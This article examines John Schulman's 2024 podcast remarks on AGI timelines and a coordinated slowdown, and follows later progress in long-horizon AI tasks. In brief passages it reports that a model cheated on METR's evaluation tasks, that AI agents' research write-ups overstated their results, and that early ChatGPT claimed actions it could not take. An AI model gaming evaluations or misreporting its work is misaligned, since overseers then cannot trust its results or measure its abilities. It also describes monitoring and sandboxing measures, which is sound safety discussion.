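# John Schulman's May 2024 interview on AGI in two or three years and a coordinated slowdown

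## Who was John Schulman in May 2024, and what did he say about AGI?

John Schulman is a machine-learning researcher who cofounded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in December 2015. On 15 May 2024, the Dwarkesh Podcast released an interview with him about how OpenAI trains its models and how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Schulman said AGI could be two or three years away, and that if it came that soon, the companies building it would probably need to agree on limits.

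The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) runs for an hour and 35 minutes and is mostly about training methods. One chapter of about twelve minutes covers what to do if AGI comes early. That chapter drew more scrutiny than a researcher's remarks usually do, partly because the two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling very capable future AI left the company that same week, and Schulman took over that work.

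### Schulman's work up to May 2024

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Schulman worked on robots, including one that tied knots. In an April 2023 interview for the university, he told Kara Manke that every demonstration had needed so much custom engineering that he doubted the methods could do anything really sophisticated. So he turned to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever scores higher.

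One of his best-known papers, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), describes a family of methods, called PPO, for making that adjustment more efficiently. The program first acts in its environment and collects data on the results. The training procedure then uses the data to improve the program's policy, its rule for choosing what to do next. Standard methods of this type make one update per sample of data, while PPO makes several passes over the same data before collecting more. In tests on simulated walking robots and Atari games, PPO beat comparable methods. It was also much simpler to implement than the earlier technique it built on.

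Language models go through two broad stages of training, and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, began *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* by asking what each stage produces. Schulman explained that in pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of web text and computer code. The resulting "base model" can produce almost any kind of text in almost any voice, and it can assign a probability to each continuation. It does not yet work well as an assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as some web pages do.

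Post-training is everything done to the model after that. It narrows the model to one persona that answers questions and carries out tasks, and it changes the target from imitating the web to producing outputs that people like and find useful. A large part of post-training at OpenAI was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters judge the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict what the raters prefer. RL then pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Schulman told Manke that the first version resembling OpenAI's current practice came from a paper by its safety team, which used Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. The team then applied the idea to summarising text. Schulman joined this work around the time GPT-3 finished training.

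Schulman later led the creation of ChatGPT. OpenAI already had models that followed instructions, but Schulman told Patel that "complete this text helpfully" was a badly defined task that confused the raters as much as the model. Chat was easier because people already had an intuitive idea of what a helpful robot should be like. OpenAI built the chat model on GPT-3.5 and tried it on 30 or 40 friends and family members, who liked it but didn't rave about it. The much stronger GPT-4 had finished training by then, and Schulman told Manke that this was why nobody inside the company was very excited about the weaker model. ChatGPT's success with the public surprised him.

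Patel introduced Schulman as the person who "leads the post-training team". Stanford HAI's short biography, *John Schulman*, says he co-led the team from 2022 to 2024. At the time of the recording, his job was to turn OpenAI's existing models into products people could use, while others were responsible for working out how to control far more capable models.

### What "AGI" meant in the conversation

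OpenAI's official definition of AGI, given in its Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that wording dates from 2018. METR also notes that definitions of AGI vary from source to source. They vary even within OpenAI, whose *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor economically valuable work.

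Schulman didn't define AGI in the podcast, and Patel didn't ask him to. When Manke had asked him for a definition a year earlier, Schulman said the term had "become a little bit vague". He said it could be defined as "AI that can match or exceed human abilities in basically every area", but GPT-4 already exceeded human ability in many ways, so what the term meant was less clear than before. There is no sign that he had this definition, or the Charter's, in mind in 2024.

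The best clue to what Schulman meant by AGI comes from just before the question of timing, when Patel asked him to picture a model that is as good to work with as a human colleague and gets things done when told to. Schulman replied that making the models slightly better at staying on track would not be all it takes "to get to AGI". In the same answer, he admitted that he couldn't say what would stop them from being "a fully functional colleague". He seems to have used the two phrases to mean more or less the same thing. If so, the AGI of this interview is a capable remote co-worker, which is a lower bar than outdoing people in basically every area, and arguably lower than the Charter's. The bar is also vague enough that two people could disagree about whether the same model clears it.

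### The week of the release

The interview was recorded a little before its release, apparently before or very close to 8 May, when OpenAI published *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Near the end, Schulman mentions a document "that we're releasing called the Model Spec", which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and Patel says he had a chance to read it beforehand. That would date the recording to at least several days before anyone outside OpenAI had reason to think of Schulman as a head of alignment.

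Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. From July 2023, OpenAI had a "superalignment" team working on the hardest version of that problem, how people can stay in control of machines far more capable than they are. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time and gave the team four years. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. On Tuesday 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Hetzner (2024) reported this in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* the next morning, the same day the podcast came out.

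By Friday, Leike had said publicly that the team sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, according to the Daily Maverick (2024), which also named Schulman as the new scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work. On 28 May, OpenAI (2024) listed him as Head of Alignment Science and put him on a new safety and security committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. The title was new, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team, and its remaining work went to the research division and Schulman.

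Many listeners therefore heard Schulman's answers as those of the person now responsible for keeping AGI under control, but when he gave them, he was in charge of making ChatGPT behave. This doesn't excuse everything in the answers, since a cofounder of a company whose stated mission is AGI might well have thought about its arrival, but it does change how prepared one could fairly expect him to be.

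### "Two or three years" and "maybe five years"

The exchange about timing starts about seventeen minutes into the interview. Patel had been asking what models would still lack once OpenAI trained them on long tasks, such as whole software projects. Schulman expected other weaknesses to remain but could not say which would be decisive. Patel said it seemed, then, that Schulman should be planning for the possibility of having AGI very soon. "I think that would be reasonable," Schulman replied.

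Patel then asked what the plan would be if AGI arrived within the next year or so. Schulman suggested that if it came "way sooner than expected", this would call for caution and perhaps going slower. Patel elaborated that in his scenario AGI came next year because it turned out to be much easier than anyone had thought, and other companies had reached a similar level. "I don't think this is going to happen next year," Schulman said, adding that the conversation was useful anyway. He then said, "It could be two or three years instead." Patel observed that this was still pretty soon. Schulman agreed, and they moved on to coordination between companies.

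More than an hour later, Patel closed the interview by asking Schulman for his "median timeline" for when AI replaces his job. Schulman replied, "Oh, it replaces my job? Maybe five years."

I think most of the confusion arises because people tend to quote these two answers as if they were the same kind of statement.

 

Schulman said "It could be two or three years" in response to a hypothetical from Patel. He thought the first date was too early, so he substituted a less implausible one to continue the thought experiment. He gave no probability, and he could have said the same thing whether he put the chance at 10% or 60%. The remark shows only that he thought AGI by then was likely enough to consider, which his earlier use of "reasonable" had already shown.

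There are hints that his central expectation was later. He described AGI within a year or so as "way sooner than expected", though he didn't say that about AGI within three years. A stronger hint comes an hour into the interview, when Patel sets aside very fast progress and asks for the "modal scenario", the most likely course of the next few years. Schulman describes AI spreading through the economy, taking on longer programming projects and helping with research, while people still direct the work. He doesn't mention AGI. When Patel turns to companies run by AI with no humans involved, Schulman calls that "looking a ways ahead".

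Schulman committed himself to more with his five-year answer. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, so taken literally, he was giving even odds that AI would replace him within five years. He was also forecasting a specific event, the replacement of a senior AI researcher. He said "maybe", and he was answering the last question of a long interview with no visible preparation, so the exact number deserves little weight. It is still a bold forecast, and he had just told Patel that AI had progressed faster since GPT-2, in 2019, than he had expected.

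The two answers are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the event is the same every year and the median is five years. The chance that it happens within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/5), or about 24% for two years and 34% for three. Someone with those odds could say both "it could be two or three years" and "maybe five years" in the same interview. This calculation treats AGI and the loss of Schulman's job as one event, but they could happen at different times. AI research is a single occupation, and AI might master it before it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Or a model might be able to do the job for some time before OpenAI let it. Patel didn't specify whether he was asking when AI could replace Schulman or when it actually would.

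Schulman named no calendar year. Counted from the episode's release, two or three years means May 2026 to May 2027, and five years means about May 2029. The episode's full title includes the phrase "plan for 2027 AGI", which matches the later end of his two or three years. The chapter heading "Plan for AGI 2025" matches Patel's "next year", which Schulman rejected in that chapter. Neither date is Schulman's forecast, though someone who saw only the episode page could easily think both were.

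Press coverage made the remark sound even more definite. *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team*, published by The Decoder in the days after the departures, said "Schulman believes that AGI will be possible within the next two to three years". This turned "could be" into a belief and left out the five years. The article used the remark as evidence against a theory then circulating, that OpenAI had cut back its safety team because it had come to think AGI was less of a danger. Schulman's actual words would have supported that argument nearly as well, since he did take early AGI seriously enough to plan for it.

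## How did he expect models to reach longer tasks, and what has happened since?

Schulman based his dates on how he expected models to move from short tasks to long ones. In May 2024, a programmer could ask a chatbot how to write a single function. Schulman told Patel that within a year or two, a model might take high-level instructions for a whole coding project, write the files, test the code and revise it based on the output.

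### Training on whole projects

Schulman said models couldn't yet do longer tasks partly because most of their training data covered single steps. He proposed training them on long projects, for example with RL. Developers could score the finished program or each step. A single final score doesn't show which of several hundred actions helped, while scoring each step means judging half-finished work. Schulman didn't choose between these methods, but he thought any kind of long-horizon training would make models "a lot better", because the area was new and easy gains remained.

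A longer task also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the project. Over 100 steps, it would succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it corrected nine in ten of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step would drop to 0.1%, and it would succeed about 90% of the time.

Schulman expected stronger models to learn such repairs from very little data. He told Patel that a large and varied training set contains a few examples of almost everything, including people recovering from problems. A strong model can generalise from those few examples to its current situation, whereas a weak one needs a lot of data for each skill.

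When Patel asked for the best evidence of such generalisation, Schulman gave examples from post-training. An assistant trained only on English conversations also behaved sensibly in Spanish, although it sometimes replied in the wrong language. Training on text alone also carried over to images. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, so OpenAI wrote a few examples ("something like 30", as Schulman remembered it) in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things. The model then became more honest about all sorts of other abilities it lacked.

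These examples are evidence that a model can pick up a general habit from a few cases. They are weaker evidence for what Schulman wanted to show, because learning to say "I can't do that" is much easier than learning to rescue a failing software project.

Patel asked whether each increase in task length, from an hour to a week to a month, would take ten times more computing power, as the "scaling laws" that relate computing power to performance in pre-training might suggest. Schulman agreed that longer tasks would need smarter models and cost more to train, but he didn't expect a clean law. He thought a model that reached a certain level might suddenly be able to handle much longer tasks, because people seem to use the same mental machinery to plan for next month as for ten years from now.

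He thought models lacked more than coherence. Human experts might still have better taste and deal better with ambiguity, which would matter most in research. Models would also face what he called mundane barriers, such as being unable to use some software, but he expected those to disappear fairly soon.

### The 100-point gain and the case for post-training

OpenAI's recent results gave Schulman some basis for his confidence in post-training. Patel pointed out that the current GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, and Schulman said most of the gain came from post-training.

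Elo is a rating system from chess. For chatbots, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the ratings summarise the results. A model rated 100 points higher should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64. People would therefore prefer the newer GPT-4 about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. That is a clear gain in how much people like the answers, but it may have little to do with finishing a week-long project.

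Schulman said the improvement came from many small changes: better data, more data, different kinds of human judgments, and more rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use. He expected OpenAI to put a larger share of its computing power into post-training. He argued that a good model's output is better than most of what is on the web, so at some point it makes more sense for the model to think for itself than to imitate web pages.

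Earlier in the interview, Patel described two ways to make models reason better. One was to have a model try many lines of thought during training and reinforce those that led to the right answer. The other was to give a trained model more computing power to reason when it answers a question. Schulman expected the best results from doing both.

Four months later, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which did both. OpenAI had used RL to teach o1 to work through problems step by step before answering, and its scores rose with more training and with more time to think. Schulman's prediction was correct, but perhaps not difficult, since he worked at the company that was building o1.

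### How long the tasks became

METR has since developed a way to measure the progress Schulman was predicting. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster.

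On this scale, GPT-4 is at about four minutes, close to the "five minutes" Patel mentioned. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 14.5 hours. So by the end of Schulman's "one or two years", the best models succeeded about half the time on self-contained software tasks longer than a working day.

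METR published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The main figures, given in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is 600 times GPT-4's four minutes, but the ratio is rough because METR changed its set of tasks along the way and mostly estimated the human times for the new ones.

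The 2025 paper attributed the longer horizons mainly to models' greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This is close to what Schulman predicted about errors. His claim that models would need little data for this is harder to check, since the leading companies don't publish what they train on.

Patel's question about computing power still has no clear answer, because METR plots task length against release dates, not training cost. Some evidence suggests, though, that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to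 five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This looks a little like the sudden jumps that Schulman thought possible, but only over a short range. Elsewhere, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple.

The growth rate of these horizons seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating also makes them harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June 2026, and that its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either number reliable.

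A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a colleague. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 14.5 hours to about one hour. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check.

Naam's critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), focuses on this. Using internal data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff assign, Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal reports that the actual horizons were about 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively.

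Other OpenAI figures are less bleak. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. So the research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete half the time are probably a few hours long, not a week. That is still far beyond anything a model could do in May 2024.

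The prediction about post-training's share of computing power is the hardest to judge, because the leading companies don't publish the split. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's first update of 2026, offers an indirect clue. It put the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of spending. This implies that RL's share was growing fast but was still fairly small. No slowdown had appeared by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year.

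The two stages have also become harder to tell apart. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in September 2026 that developers now train models on large amounts of machine-written reasoning before the final RL. He estimated that this gets a model 80% of the way to its final form. The practice is roughly what one would expect from Schulman's argument about the quality of a model's own output.

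### Taste, ambiguity and AI research

Schulman's guess about what would still be missing has held up well. The November update from Kinniment and colleagues includes a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR to use. METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

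Models also have trouble with ambiguity. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could come up with a new idea (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers picked a training technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked AI agents to invent something that worked as well, and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups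 overstated their results.

This comparison is demanding because the human technique had already worked well enough to publish, and most human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. It is also only one technique. Still, 15% after so many experiments suggests that the models' weakness was knowing what to try, which is roughly what Schulman meant by taste.

But models now do much of the work around those ideas. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which ideas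 to pursue.

Forecasts like Schulman's depend on whether all this code makes AI improve faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

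The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up.

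Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, 45 times as much code came with only twice as much progress, so writing code was evidently not the main thing holding the research back.

### Schulman's forecasts in September 2026

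Schulman returned to the podcast in September 2026, by then as chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed him with Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten. This time, Patel asked for a date for each of three milestones. Zhang (张) reported the answers for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement).

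| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote worker that can carry out a complex month-long project and collaborate with people | About 1 year, but uneven | 3 years | 1 year with good software interfaces, 2 through a browser |
| AI researchers ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
| Better than top human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years | 5 to 10 years |

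The remote worker is the closest match to the AGI of the 2024 interview, where Patel described a model as good to work with as a human colleague. Schulman's "two or three years" meant between May 2026 and May 2027. His new answer is about September 2027, and only for a version that would be good at some things and less good at others. If the two thresholds are the same, his date is now four to sixteen months later. But he only thought the earlier date was possible, whereas he seems to expect the new one, so he may not have changed his mind.

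Current models still fall short of this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a person's. The two leading models scored 65% on average. Newer models came out in November, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

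No AI model made researchers ten times as productive in 2024. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a model released four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A gain of that size every four months would make researchers ten times as fast as with Opus 4.6 after about 16 months. But a script's running time is easy to measure, and the evidence on judgment suggests that progress will be slower where success is harder to define.

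The third milestone, being better than top experts at all computer-based work, is much stricter than anything Schulman had put a date on before. In 2024, he gave "maybe five years" for AI to replace him in his own job, or about May 2029. The third milestone would include that job and many others, and he now expected it between September 2029 and September 2030. He expected AI to reach that level earlier in AI research, because it involves so much code and mathematics. His new forecast therefore fits the old one quite well.

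His two-year date for tenfold productivity was much earlier than O'Neill's, but he was not confident that progress would be smooth. He told Patel that when a new model comes out, people decide it is AGI, and after a month or so it "starts to feel dumb". Each model catches up with people in some areas, and then its weaker judgment, or its inability to check its own work well enough, becomes the bottleneck. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. He found it hard to predict how many more times the cycle would repeat.

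## What slowdown did he describe, and was it a plan?

Schulman's first suggestion to Patel in 2024 was that, if AGI arrived early, OpenAI "might want to slow down a little bit on training and deployment" until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. Patel said OpenAI presumably took care already, since it tested models before releasing them, and asked what extra care would mean. Schulman said OpenAI might not train the next, even smarter model, or might train it only in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It also might not deploy the AGI at scale.

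Patel then supposed that other companies had reached the same level. One company's restraint would achieve little then, and Schulman said that everyone would need to agree on "reasonable limits". Developers could pause further training, pause deployment, or avoid kinds of training that seemed riskier, though he didn't say which. He thought an agreement was possible because only a few organisations had the money and expertise to train the largest models, but he wasn't sure how long it would hold.

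### What the pause would wait for

Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for, and Schulman at first replied with the list of things they could pause. Patel asked again what they would be waiting for if AGI arrived in two years, everybody was "freaking out" and the companies had stopped. "I don't have a good answer to that," Schulman said, adding that getting everyone to coordinate at all would be a pretty good scenario.

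When Patel pressed him again, Schulman gave a condition for ending the pause. If developers were reasonably coordinated and felt they could solve the technical problems of alignment "well enough", they could deploy AI that would carry out people's wishes, with protection against catastrophic misuse. He gave no test for whether the companies had met this condition and named nobody to apply one.

When Patel asked what the evidence would look like, Schulman described an alternative to a pause. He hoped a lockdown would never be necessary, because it would lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". He preferred that developers keep releasing models that were each a little better than the last, improve safety in step with capability, and slow down if things began to look scary.

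Gradual release doesn't help if capability jumps suddenly. Schulman said he had no "generic answer" for how to tell whether such a system was safe, but he named some precautions. Developers would run many tests during training for misbehaviour and unexpected leaps in ability. Before release, they would try the system in simulated deployments, and red teams would try to make it fail under harsher conditions than real use. After release, a monitoring system, possibly another AI, would watch for trouble. He wanted these precautions layered, so that a model that seemed well behaved and hard to misuse would still be monitored.

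The outcome of a pause may be uncertain even if everyone respects it. *Import AI 388* (Clark, 2024) describes simulation games in which players act out an AI race. Sometimes the players agreed to slow down until they could verify with very high confidence that AGI was safe, and nobody managed to break the agreement. Even then, the organisers typically had to roll dice to decide how the scenario ended.

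### Why it would take an agreement

"The game theory is a little tough to think through," Schulman told Patel. In a simple version, two labs each choose to pause or race. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. Lab A's result comes first in each pair.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, and Lab B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

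This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives it for rival countries. In its model, each country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses alone to work on safety loses ground immediately, while the danger from misaligned AI comes later. So each country does less safety work than would be best for everyone.

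If a penalty takes 2 from the payoff of any lab that races, racing against a lab that pauses is worth 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from pausing. Racing against a lab that also races is worth 0, which is less than the 1 from pausing. Each lab then does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

But the penalty works only if someone detects the racing. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, the average penalty is 2*q*. Racing gains a lab one point in either column, so pausing is the better choice only if 2*q* > 1, which means inspectors must catch more than half of the cheats. Schulman didn't say who would inspect the labs or impose the penalty. He came closest to addressing this much later in the interview, when he discussed what to do if companies run entirely by AI outcompeted those that kept people in charge. He said that would need regulation, which either every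 country or all the model providers would have to accept.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the ability to detect cheating probably also makes an agreement more stable, because a party that cheats finds it harder to build a large lead and so has less to gain.

The table may be too gloomy, because it values winning the race at 4 however dangerous the race is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does, as in the table. When the risk is high, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If the danger reduces the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, for example, each lab does best to pause if the other pauses, but still does best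 to race if the other races. The labs could end up both pausing or both racing, and to pause they mostly need confidence that the other will do the same.

That confidence depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news rules out these equilibria in their basic model, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop.

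Schulman's preferred course, with safety keeping up with capability, is close to what Fudenberg and Koh (2026) call pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, safety work advances at a fixed speed, and there is no risk of disaster as long as the best AI stays within what that work can handle. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and by 5% if both keep to the speed of safety work, which is half as fast. If the risk is constant once they pull ahead of safety, both firms are better off pacing together when that risk exceeds 5% a year, because racing adds only five percentage points of growth.

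The threshold is (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety work as a fraction of top speed and α − β is the growth rate of profits when both race. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so the result doesn't require concern for the public. In a middle range of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so restraint isn't guaranteed. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models for a while, since a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

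So a coordinated slowdown may be possible even without a regulator, but in all of these models a great deal depends on what the labs can observe about each other, which Schulman didn't mention.

### The critics and Zvi's reply

Nathan Labenz discussed the interview within days of its release in *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said he appreciated Schulman's candour but heard no robust plan. He also said Schulman was "expecting" AGI in two to three years, a firmer claim than Schulman had made.

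His guest, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI under his first name, hadn't seen the interview yet. Based on Labenz's description, Zvi called Schulman's position the "second best plan". He thought the best plan would be to work out what to do, and the second best was to admit that you don't know and start from scratch.

After going through the interview, Zvi (2024) wrote in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* that he was "pleasantly surprised and impressed", especially by Schulman's willingness to say when he didn't know something. Zvi had never heard a good plan for AGI arriving early in several places at once. He thought Schulman's speculations pointed roughly in the right direction but involved far too little slowing down and alarm. He suspected that people at OpenAI had a very weak notion of AGI in mind, and that Schulman hadn't fully considered what it would mean for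 an AI to do his job.

Zvi posted his review on LessWrong, where many readers worry about AI risk, and some were less forgiving than he was. One objected to how often Schulman hedged with "maybe". To this commenter, sandboxing a dangerous model and limiting its deployment seemed like the bare minimum, and Schulman appeared to be guessing from general experience, without a company plan. Another found the interview terrifying because Schulman seemed to have thought so little about what would follow AGI. This commenter also claimed he accepted that OpenAI reasonably expected AGI in about one to five years, but he had only called it reasonable to plan for the possibility.

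The charge that Schulman's answers were guesswork seems fair. Zvi's defence of him is also fair, because Schulman wasn't yet in charge of alignment and inventing a plan on the spot would have done no good. But it is a weaker defence of OpenAI, which had been trying to build AGI for more than eight years. The company's own publications are better evidence of whether it had a plan than one employee's memory of them.

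### What OpenAI had already put in writing

OpenAI made its firmest promise about rivals in its 2018 Charter, which said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The Charter's promise to help a rival covers a race with one clear leader that OpenAI trusts, but Patel had asked about several companies at about the same level, possibly with OpenAI in front. The Charter gives no method for deciding which rivals qualify and leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter also couldn't oblige anyone to help OpenAI in return. Euronews (2026) reported that the promise is missing from the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026.

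Much of what Schulman told Patel was already OpenAI's policy, or at least its opinion. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI favoured gradual deployment for much the same reasons he gave, and expected that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. It suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, but didn't propose any.

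OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) went further. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in it that developers could collectively agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to audit the largest projects and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it do so. Schulman's answer lacked these means of detection and enforcement, though he must have known about the proposal, because they thank him in the acknowledgements.

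But the document offers "initial thinking", and OpenAI didn't commit to slowing down under any particular circumstances. It is about superintelligence, which it describes as dramatically more capable than AGI, so the kind of AGI Schulman and Patel were discussing might not have met the threshold. It also argues that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

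OpenAI had an idea of what labs might wait for during a pause. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) outlined the superalignment team's plan to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team's four-year schedule ran until July 2027, two months past the end of Schulman's "two or three years", so even on schedule the work might have finished after AGI arrived. Schulman didn't mention the team in his answers about the pause.

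The most specific document was the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published as a beta version in December 2023. The company would score each advanced model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) gave examples of these risks, including help with malware or with nuclear and biological weapons. OpenAI would score the model before and after adding safeguards. It wouldn't deploy a model that still scored above medium with safeguards, or further develop one that still scored above high.

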